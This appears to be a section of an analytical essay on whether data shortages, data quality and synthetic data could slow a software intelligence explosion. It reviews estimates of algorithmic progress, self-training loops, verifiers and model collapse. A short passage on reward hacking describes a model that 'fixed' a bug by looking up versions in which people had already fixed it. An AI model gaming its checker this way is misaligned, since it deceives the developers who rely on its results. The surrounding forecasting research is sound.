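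### Whether the loop needs more text

A shortage of text could delay a software intelligence explosion, but Davidson argues in his essay for Forethought that it could not stall one. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, he writes, and software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't need a growing dataset. He adds that experiments use up compute but not data, because researchers can reuse the same dataset. This is his reply to a possible objection that past progress required more and more experiments, and therefore more data.

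He is right that experiments need no new text, and running more copies of an existing model needs none either. But a company might also want to use the compute it saves to train a more capable model, and then the supply of text matters.

Suppose a new network design halves the compute needed to process each token but doesn't change how much the model learns from it. The company's chips can now do twice as much training. Under the Chinchilla rule, it should train a model 1.4 times as large on 1.4 times as much text. After ten such improvements, it would need 32 times as much text. If it has no more text, it can only enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the benefit of doing so levels off after a hundredfold gain, or fewer than seven doublings.

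The dataset can stay the same size only if sample efficiency improves too. If the Chinchilla rule still holds, sample efficiency has to rise by the square root of the overall gain in software efficiency. When software efficiency triples in a year, a model has to learn as much from one token as it previously learned from 1.7. If software efficiency grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess for recent years, the figure is 3.2 tokens.

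Nobody knows whether past progress met this condition, because the usual estimates measure how much compute a given capability requires, not how much text. Chinchilla, for example, counts as software progress because it outperformed Gopher with slightly less compute, but it needed almost five times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues say they don't know precisely what fraction of efficiency gains comes from doing more with less data, and Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. His definition of software progress therefore assumes a saving in data that existing measurements don't establish.

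Growing datasets may also have made other improvements look more effective than they would have been with a fixed dataset. Davidson points out that scale-dependent innovations benefit from more data as well as more compute, and accepts that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r. Even the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall from 1.9 to 0.95, which is too low for an explosion. Davidson calls this a compute bottleneck because the stock of chips is roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion. But if a company could keep adding chips and had no more text, some of the same innovations might still help less than expected, and the bottleneck would be data.

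The experiments by Kim and colleagues give Davidson some support. Developers have had little reason to economise on text while they could get more of it, and a university group found large savings with techniques that were already well known. Automated researchers might find many more. But these particular savings require much more compute per token. A company can supply that more easily while its stock of chips is growing. During a software intelligence explosion, the extra compute would have to come from the company's own efficiency gains, leaving less for experiments and for running AI researchers.

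A shortage of text would probably weaken the self-improvement loop without stopping it, because more efficient software would still let a company run more copies of its models. Even a modest weakening could matter, since reducing r by between a sixth and a half would bring Ho and Whitfill's central estimates down to 1.

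## What past progress came from: better data, a few large ideas, many small ones

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate past software progress, so they depend on where that progress came from. A company with a fixed stock of chips cannot repeat gains that came from ever larger training runs, and it can remove the worst pages from a web crawl only once. Researchers have only recently begun to separate these sources, and their results differ partly because they measure different things.

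### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers infer the speed of software progress from lists of published models, using each model's release date, training compute and measured performance. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI describes two methods, one of which is to choose a level of performance and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Ho and colleagues, used this method to check its main estimate. Few models have both a known compute figure and comparable scores, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

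The other method is to fit an equation to the whole list. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also by Ho and colleagues, did this for 230 models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes the equation as:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The terms q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, while A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that both kinds of efficiency grow exponentially, and so arrived at the threefold yearly gain that earlier estimates of r relied on.

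Their assumption implies that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill objects that developers with better unpublished methods may also choose different amounts of compute, in which case the equation cannot separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. Ho accepts that this bias could make his estimate too high or too low, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than he estimated.

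The table shows the main estimates in Ho's review, including those by Scher (2025) and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The ranges are not strictly comparable. For example, Scher's is an 80% interval, while the range for direct comparisons covers all the individual results.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
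| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparisons | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

These figures mostly describe pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use in post-training. Ho's own best guess, which covers both, is tenfold a year. Ho calculates a lower gain, two- to fivefold a year, from a simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

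The separate term for data matters because a company that has run out of new text needs models that learn more from each token. Ho and colleagues found that most of the gain was in q_D, and Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck. But Ho now calls the finding weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to q_N. A rise in q_D could also come from developers training on better text rather than from models learning more from the same text.

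Ho's best guess is that models become ten times as efficient each year, but he finds this hard to reconcile with how they have changed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2. At that rate, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data and innovations whose benefits depend on scale are both important explanations.

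### Better data

Ho thinks the best argument for the importance of data comes from Beren Millidge, who wrote in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge compares Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. He regards their architectures and training methods as practically identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests researchers use to compare models. Millidge also cites how much the large laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year.

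He presents this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. Some of the improvement may also be narrower than it looks, if developers chose data to raise test scores. For a cleaner comparison, Millidge suggested training an old and a new architecture on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute.

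In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published an experiment along these lines. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public dataset and one published recipe, meaning everything except the data, such as the architecture and training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

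Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each. They also trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to find out how much extra compute would produce a given improvement in score. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved scores as much as using 12.0 times as much compute. Switching recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times as much.

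Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but upgrading recipe and dataset together was worth only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But the gap between 44-fold and 15-fold means that either the gains overlap or the conversion from scores into compute is imprecise.

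The choice of tests affects the result too. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because a multiple-choice test in everyday English barely measures knowledge of code or patents. The order might be different on a coding test.

The experiment's small scale is a more serious limitation. Its largest training runs used roughly 1/500,000 of the compute used to train the largest Qwen3 model. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Strict filtering can even harm large models, because it leaves so little text that they must train on it many times. By contrast, many recipe improvements stop very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so small models hardly benefit from them.

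Other work supports this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by J. Tillman, cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the claim that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A 2024 comparison of datasets used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, considerably more than Patel and Han had. Its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, but most earlier web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

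The experiment also left out synthetic data, demonstrations by human experts and new sources of text. These include the specialised material that Millidge considers most important. The experiment therefore supports his conclusion with evidence from a different kind of improvement, better selection of web pages, and data's total contribution could be larger than 12-fold.

Steven Byrnes arrives at a similar balance in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). His example is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and fitting the software to the chips 2.5. He chose these numbers to show that his account is plausible, and did not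 measure them separately.

### Two ideas that grow with scale

Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, after the field had already made its largest change, the move to Transformers. Before Transformers, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model to find out how the gap between them changes with compute.

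Their models were tiny, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and all learned from the same collection of web text. For each design, they plotted the best loss obtainable at each level of compute, after subtracting 1.9 as the part no model can remove. With C again standing for training compute, the remainder shrank in proportion to:

- C^−0.093 for a modern Transformer
- C^−0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components
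- C^−0.067 for an LSTM

The small gap between the first and last exponents means that each time a Transformer's compute grows 10-fold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77-fold for 2017 training runs. Later improvements to the Transformer barely changed the exponent, so their benefit stays about the same at every scale.

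The other large change was the Chinchilla rule. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model, with relatively little extra text. Their formula calls for about 43 billion tokens in a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while the Chinchilla rule calls for about 210 billion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at this scale, and more in larger runs. This gain came from using more text, so a company that is short of text can't repeat it.

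They then extrapolate their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, rebalancing model size and data for 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale for 2.6. Together these make training about 3,360 times as efficient as in 2012, and the first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a larger total, about 22,000, and attributed only about 20% of it to the Transformer, but it treated the Transformer's advantage as a single factor of about 7.

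Gundlach and colleagues argue that AI efficiency can appear to improve steadily even when nobody is making new discoveries. They imagine a developer who trains the same design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts, in larger and larger runs. The design's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant two times that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who uses the LSTM comparison would predict continued progress even if research had stopped.

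The weak point of this estimate is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper extended the lines to 10^23 FLOP, a million times further, and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Ho calls this heroic, since the relationship between scale and efficiency might itself change with scale. The revised version extrapolates less far, but its result is still extremely sensitive to the gap between the exponents. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The two large changes account for most of the gain in every version the researchers tried, so their share is better established than the total.

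Some evidence also counts against the whole explanation. If most progress since 2018 came from scaling up the Transformer, models with equal compute should have improved much more slowly after that year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown, but compute rose so closely with release date in the data that the test had little power to detect one. Ho adds that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

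Readers have drawn opposite conclusions about data from the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Some took the part of the gain it leaves unexplained as evidence for Millidge's view. Others replied that this part was small, a factor of about three in the version they were discussing, so data could have contributed very little. One of the paper's co-authors rejected both readings because the paper measures loss on a fixed kind of text, and how loss relates to performance on real tasks is not well understood. Data full of worked mathematics might make a model much more useful while hardly improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. The Transformer could therefore account for most of the improvement in loss while data accounts for most of the recent improvement in test scores.

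### Many small improvements

Researchers also steadily publish smaller changes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and occasionally by 10. He guessed that together they raise efficiency about fourfold a year.

The gains measured in public experiments are much smaller. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual components of the Transformer, most were worth less than a factor of two. The product of the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM at this small scale, was 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar test on a small version of GPT-2, where three well-known improvements together were worth a factor of 3.5, close to the 3.7 that Patel and Han found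 for recipes.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than tenfold. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical peak speed, buys more chips, and finds that delays in communication between them reduce this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might claim a 1.5-fold gain, although the company has only kept the benefit of the chips it bought. Published figures fit this account. Large training runs since 2019 have used about 30% to 55% of peak speed, with no strong upward trend.

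Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Amodei has also seen methods that companies keep secret. Gundlach and colleagues cover public methods only up to mid-2023. A critic of Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including Muon, a new optimiser that he thinks is worth a factor of two on its own. Small improvements may therefore have contributed more than these experiments found, especially in the last three years. But multiplying separate results together would probably overstate their total contribution.

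### Which gains automated researchers could repeat

During a software intelligence explosion, gains that depend on larger training runs would largely disappear, however many AI researchers a company had. Tillman's estimate of this effect, published by Forethought, uses figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. By this estimate, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. It would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, if compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues quote a slightly wider gap from the same research, with efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year in the largest runs and 1.5-fold in small ones.

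Either comparison would cut r by about half, which could roughly cancel the increase from Ho's faster estimate of overall progress.

Halving may be too generous, because most of the 155-fold gain at fixed compute still comes from the switch to the Transformer. Without another idea of that size, only the smaller improvements remain. If those raised efficiency 2.6-fold from 2017 to 2023, they doubled it only about once every four years. But this estimate leaves out better data and post-training, which have probably contributed most of the recent progress.

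Scale also affects how easily researchers can find such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that looks unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment might be extremely valuable in a large run. Davidson thinks small experiments are often informative enough, and adds that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson thinks Davidson overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. Leading laboratories can run tests on hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that a university would miss. An automated laboratory would start with the same advantage but would have to divide those chips among far more researchers.

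Tillman suggests that scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of ideas workable, a company that reaches full automation with very large training runs may have many unexplored ideas available at once. Good ideas would also be easier to recognise, since their advantages would be large, and choosing between them would require less research taste. This is possible, but there is little past evidence about how many such ideas there are.

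Progress in data may depend less on compute. Ho raises the possibility that a company could sustain an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, though he doesn't know how far this could go. Selecting better web pages is less promising as a permanent source of gains, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, and selection can only improve a fixed collection so much. If a large share of past progress came from selection, extrapolating the trend overstates how much progress is left.

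Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that past improvements to datasets look like work that automated researchers could do well. They could propose a filter, train models with and without it, and keep whichever version scored higher. This work requires little originality and produces clear results, so automation could speed it up considerably. But faster curation would not add to the stock of data, and would reach its limit sooner. If filters that help small models hurt large ones, the quick experiments that make this work easy to automate would also be the most likely to mislead. Automated researchers would then need larger, more expensive tests, and would again be competing for chips.

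Patel and Han think progress in pretraining will stall if synthetic data adds little to the existing stock of data, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

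## Making training data without people

Synthetic data is training data that AI systems produce. It would let a company use computing power to make the data it lacks. A model can write as much text as its owner will pay for, but text that contains only what the model has already learned, including its mistakes, may do very little to improve the next model. The usefulness of synthetic data therefore depends largely on whether something outside the model can separate good output from bad.

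### From attempts to training data

Suppose a company wants a model to improve at algebra. Engineers give it thousands of problems with known answers and have it write 50 solutions to each. A program checks each final answer against the known one and discards the solutions that got it wrong. The company trains the model to imitate the remaining solutions, then repeats the process with the improved model, which can now solve some problems it couldn't solve before. Chen and colleagues trace this loop to a method called STaR and say it is still the basis of self-training for reasoning.

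The loop works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but it can only keep answers the model produces. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses the view that self-training mostly "sharpens" a model, so that it more often gives the good answers it could already give occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can learn to solve it reliably, but if it never solves the problem, the loop has no correct answer to keep.

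Reinforcement learning with checked rewards also uses failed attempts, comparing them with successful attempts at the same task. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so tasks can't be too easy or too hard for the model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, heard that a model should succeed at a new task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, developers might drop the task for harder ones.

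Training on tasks of varying difficulty can take a model beyond its initial abilities. As it masters the easier tasks, it begins to succeed occasionally at tasks it always failed before, and training can build on those successes. This may be how sharpening gradually produces new abilities. Epoch AI notes that scaling up reinforcement learning makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of computation per answer. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise attribute recent major gains in capability to more compute for reinforcement learning.

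The gains do not always last. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's success rate at coding rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the score measured real success throughout. Checking only final answers also lets through faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Some systems therefore score each step of a solution, but labeling individual steps takes much more work than checking the answer.

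### Rewriting text and copying other models

For pretraining, the simplest kind of synthetic data is a rewrite of human-written text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a model rewrites each web page as an encyclopedia article and the developer trains on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals.

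The best evidence on whether this helps comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a Meta study by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, comparing ordinary web pages with rewritten pages and "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as ordinary pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and training only on textbooks was notably worse.

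So synthetic text could supplement human text but not replace it. The gain may also be smaller for companies that already clean their data, because the ordinary pages came from an unfiltered web crawl and rewriting probably did some of the same cleaning. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more, and that increasing the generator's size beyond about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. If that holds for other kinds of data, a more capable model will not automatically produce better training material for its successor.

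In distillation, one model learns from the output of another, usually a stronger one. According to Transformer, smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute several times this way, and Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly distilled its models. Distillation helps followers catch up, but the company with the best model has no better one to learn from.

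A company can still create a better teacher from its own models, for example by combining them into an ensemble, as Kim and colleagues did. It can also let a model think for much longer than usual and train the next model to reach the same answers quickly. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which searched ahead to find better moves than its first guesses, trained itself to guess those moves, and then searched again with better first guesses.

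Another approach, which Chen and colleagues say did not exist before 2026, gives one copy of the model a hint, such as a reference solution, and trains a second copy without the hint to match the first copy's answers word by word. But the second copy may learn the wrong thing. A model with a hint tends to write shorter, more direct answers, and in some experiments the second copy mostly picked up this style.

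### Models that set their own problems

All these methods need problems, and in self-play the model writes those too. R-Zero, for example, makes two copies of a base model. One, the Challenger, writes problems at the edge of what the other, the Solver, can do, and both improve together without any tasks from people. *SPADE* (2026) describes a related design in which a single model plays both parts and earns a reward for problems that it solves only some of the time.

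Self-play may stop helping after only a few rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested the model after each round on math problems it had not trained on. Accuracy peaked at the fourth round and declined through the fifteenth. The decline did not show up in four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's output. This was one small model, so accuracy could peak later with a larger model or a better design.

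Such loops break down for at least two reasons. Some treat the model's most common answer as correct because nobody has supplied the right one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* discusses experiments in which this worked at first, but prolonged training led the model to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed. The problems can also become too similar. Chen and colleagues cite work in which the model that set the problems settled on the narrow range that earned it rewards, leaving the solver little new to learn.

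### Why hard problems need better checkers

Even a good checker produces poor data if correct answers are rare enough. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 5% are right. The checker passes every right answer and only 2% of the wrong ones. It keeps 50 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so about 28% of the kept data is wrong.

Now suppose the problems are harder and only 0.5% of attempts are right. The same checker keeps 5 right answers and about 20 wrong ones, so 20% of the kept data is right. The checker is as accurate as before, but wrong attempts now outnumber right ones by 199 to 1. The table shows the share of kept data that is right at several levels of difficulty, for this checker and for one that is ten times as strict.

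| Attempts that are right | Checker passes 2% of wrong answers | Checker passes 0.2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 in 64 | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 128 | 28% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 72% |

The middle rows show the minimum success rates that people in the industry gave Barber and Denain. At those rates, if a checker accepted one wrong answer in 50, more than half of the answers it kept would be wrong. For a problem ten times as hard, the checker would need to be about ten times as strict to maintain the quality of the data.

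If two checkers each pass 2% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.04% of wrong answers will get past both. Two copies of the same model probably make related mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a "self-confirming loop", in which the model that judges the answers shares the blind spots of the model that wrote them. Training then reinforces the errors the model is most confident about.

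The calculation also assumes that the 2% stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, it tends to rise, because training also strengthens tricks that fool the checker. This problem is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named it as a top concern. One model that was supposed to fix a bug looked up later versions of the program, in which people had already fixed it. Developers had to revise their scoring programs many times to block such tricks.

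### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained this way lose the rarer parts of what they have learned and eventually degenerate. This degeneration, known as model collapse, became the standard objection to synthetic data.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, isolate one cause with a simple calculation. Imagine a model that only knows how often each of several words occurs. It generates N words, and its successor learns the frequencies from that sample alone. If a rare word happens not to appear, no later generation can recover it. Let V be the probability that two randomly chosen words differ, which is a measure of diversity. On average:

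V in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × V

Average diversity halves in about 69 generations with samples of 100 words, and in about 693 generations with samples of 1,000 words. Large samples make this kind of loss very slow. Real models can degrade much faster because they also make systematic errors, which the calculation leaves out.

Collapse of this kind requires each generation's output to replace the data before it, but companies have no reason to throw away their human-written text. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that a model avoids collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. Other researchers have found that even a small proportion of synthetic data can do harm. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation and found that the effect depended on the type of text. Rewritten pages caused no degradation, while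 mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed patterns that theories of collapse predict.

Nobody has established how much real data actual language models need to avoid degenerating. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Zenil that a model degenerates if the share of outside data falls towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now call such a condition too strong. In their calculation, each generation mixes some real data with the previous model's output. If the real share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only a tenth of the model's original error remains after nine generations, and the error eventually disappears. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error never disappears. The real share approaches zero in both cases, so the outcome depends on the total correction over time. These results ignore sampling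 noise, and the samples must grow fast enough to suppress it.

An outside check can also prevent collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a check, the digits degenerated. When a verifier removed the poor images in each round, the digits became sharper and eventually looked similar to those from a generator trained on the full collection of 60,000 pictures. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases in which checked synthetic data was better to train on than the full set of human-written data.

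The verifier's bias limits this improvement, though. Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining moves the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter verifier with the same bias changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. *Grounded Scaling* reaches a similar conclusion and puts a bound on the damage. The bound grows with the square root of the gap between the verifier and the truth, so halving the bound requires making the gap four times smaller.

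### What the proofs do and do not rule out

Some formal results seem to rule out self-improvement. Zenil and colleagues show that if a company trains a new model solely to match the output of an old one, only an exact copy reaches the lowest possible loss. Imitation alone therefore does not favor a model that is better than its predecessor, although errors in training may still make the new model different.

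The proof does not apply when something other than imitation determines what counts as success. A chess program can generate all its own games, but the rules determine who won. A system that writes proofs can invent its own theorems, as long as a separate program rejects invalid steps. In both cases, the share of human-written data can fall to zero without creating the closed loop the proof requires. Zenil and colleagues say that self-play and formal proof are not counterexamples to their argument, because both have an outside standard.

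Another result, the data-processing inequality, is that processing a dataset can't increase the information it contains about the outside world. If a company's data contain nothing about how a new material behaves, its models can't learn this by reasoning alone. But the inequality limits only the information in the data, and a real learner may have extracted only a small part of it.

Suppose a coin is hidden in one of 1,024 boxes. Finding it gives 10 bits of information, since it takes 10 yes-or-no questions to narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. Someone with time to open only half the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average. Opening more boxes doesn't change what they contain, but the searcher learns more. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds a theory around this difference and argues that computation can create information useful to a learner with limited computing power. This may be why rewritten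 web pages can help a model even though they contain few new facts.

A training loop is still difficult to build when the standard for judging the work also has to improve. The rules of chess stay fixed, but an intelligence explosion would involve new kinds of work and better ways of judging it. As AI systems take over more of the judging, fewer outside checks remain to catch their mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new information again.

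### Where checking is cheap and where it is not

The reliability of synthetic data varies with the subject. Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of check, and observe that self-improvement has worked best with those at the top of the ranking:

- Proof-checking programs never accept an invalid proof, though they work only for problems that people can state formally.
- Running a piece of code and testing it is reliable but incomplete, since bad code can pass every test.
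- A model trained or instructed to act as a judge can assess almost anything, but only as well as it understands the subject.
- A model's confidence in its own answer costs nothing to measure and is the easiest signal to exploit.

This is why most self-play research has focused on mathematics and code, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes. Even code can be only partly checked. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

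For essays, business advice or the choice of a research project, the usual substitute is a model acting as a judge. Chen and colleagues report that such judges agree with people about 80% of the time, and that they favour longer answers and their own writing. The agreement rate doesn't measure how many bad answers a judge passes. But by the earlier calculation, if 5% of attempts were good and a judge passed all of those and 20% of the bad ones, only 21% of the kept data would be good.

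Researchers are looking for ways to do without a checker. *G-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to open-ended writing, describes earlier methods that reward a model for assigning a high probability to a reference answer. These methods need no judge, but someone still has to supply the reference answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that no method for such subjects yet approaches the reliability of checking code by running it.

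Companies can fairly easily generate training data for AI research tasks with measurable results, such as speeding up training, but it is much harder to score a decision to spend six months on one project instead of another. Synthetic data may therefore help self-improvement most in the parts of research that AI systems already do best.

### The human-quality ceiling

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that improving data will become harder once AI systems reach the level of the best people, which he calls the human-quality ceiling. This is the quality of the best data a company can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. An example of such data is an expert's step-by-step account of how to design an experiment.

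Below the ceiling, a company only has to extract quality that already exists. It can filter out bad web pages, pay an expert for a demonstration, or train a model to reproduce a complex piece of software. Davidson thinks past improvements in data have only moved quality towards the ceiling, and that companies are now close to it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from crowds of ordinary workers to experts with professional credentials.

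Nobody can demonstrate work above the ceiling, so AI systems have to construct the data. One way is to think about a problem for a long time, produce a better solution than any in the training data, and train the next model on it. Another is to design tasks that reward better work than anyone has yet done. For example, a scoring program can reward a faster algorithm even if its designer doesn't know how to write one. Davidson points out that human experts already build environments that lead models to solutions above the ceiling, so he expects a one-time slowdown there rather than an end to progress. He concludes that forecasts based on past trends are too aggressive if they ignore the slowdown.

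The compute needed for longer thinking gives some idea of how large the slowdown could be. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra compute to answer a question, such as taking a vote among many attempts or having several models debate. The largest improvement over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, and it took about 20 times as much compute. A company would use that extra compute once for each piece of training data, leaving less for other research, and the next model might then give similar answers with much less compute.

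AI systems are not always good teachers, even below the ceiling. On the SkillsBench test, instructions written by people raised AI agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models made no measurable difference. The agents read the instructions while working rather than training on them, so the result is only indirect evidence about training data.

There is also evidence against a large slowdown. Davidson acknowledges that data in many fields have been approaching the ceiling for some time, and that if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small. METR reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose faster after October 2025, even though companies were already relying on expert data by then. However, AI assistance was speeding up research over the same period and could have hidden a slowdown. A better test would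 compare progress in subjects where the data are already close to expert level with progress in subjects where they are not.

Mathematics comes closest to providing one. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from AI systems, including a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a proof-checking program can read. If these results hold up, the best human work does not limit what AI can achieve in a subject where answers can be checked easily and reliably. However, the results show what models can do with a great deal of computation per problem, not whether training on such work makes the next model better. They also provide little evidence about subjects without a proof checker.

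### The market for expert data

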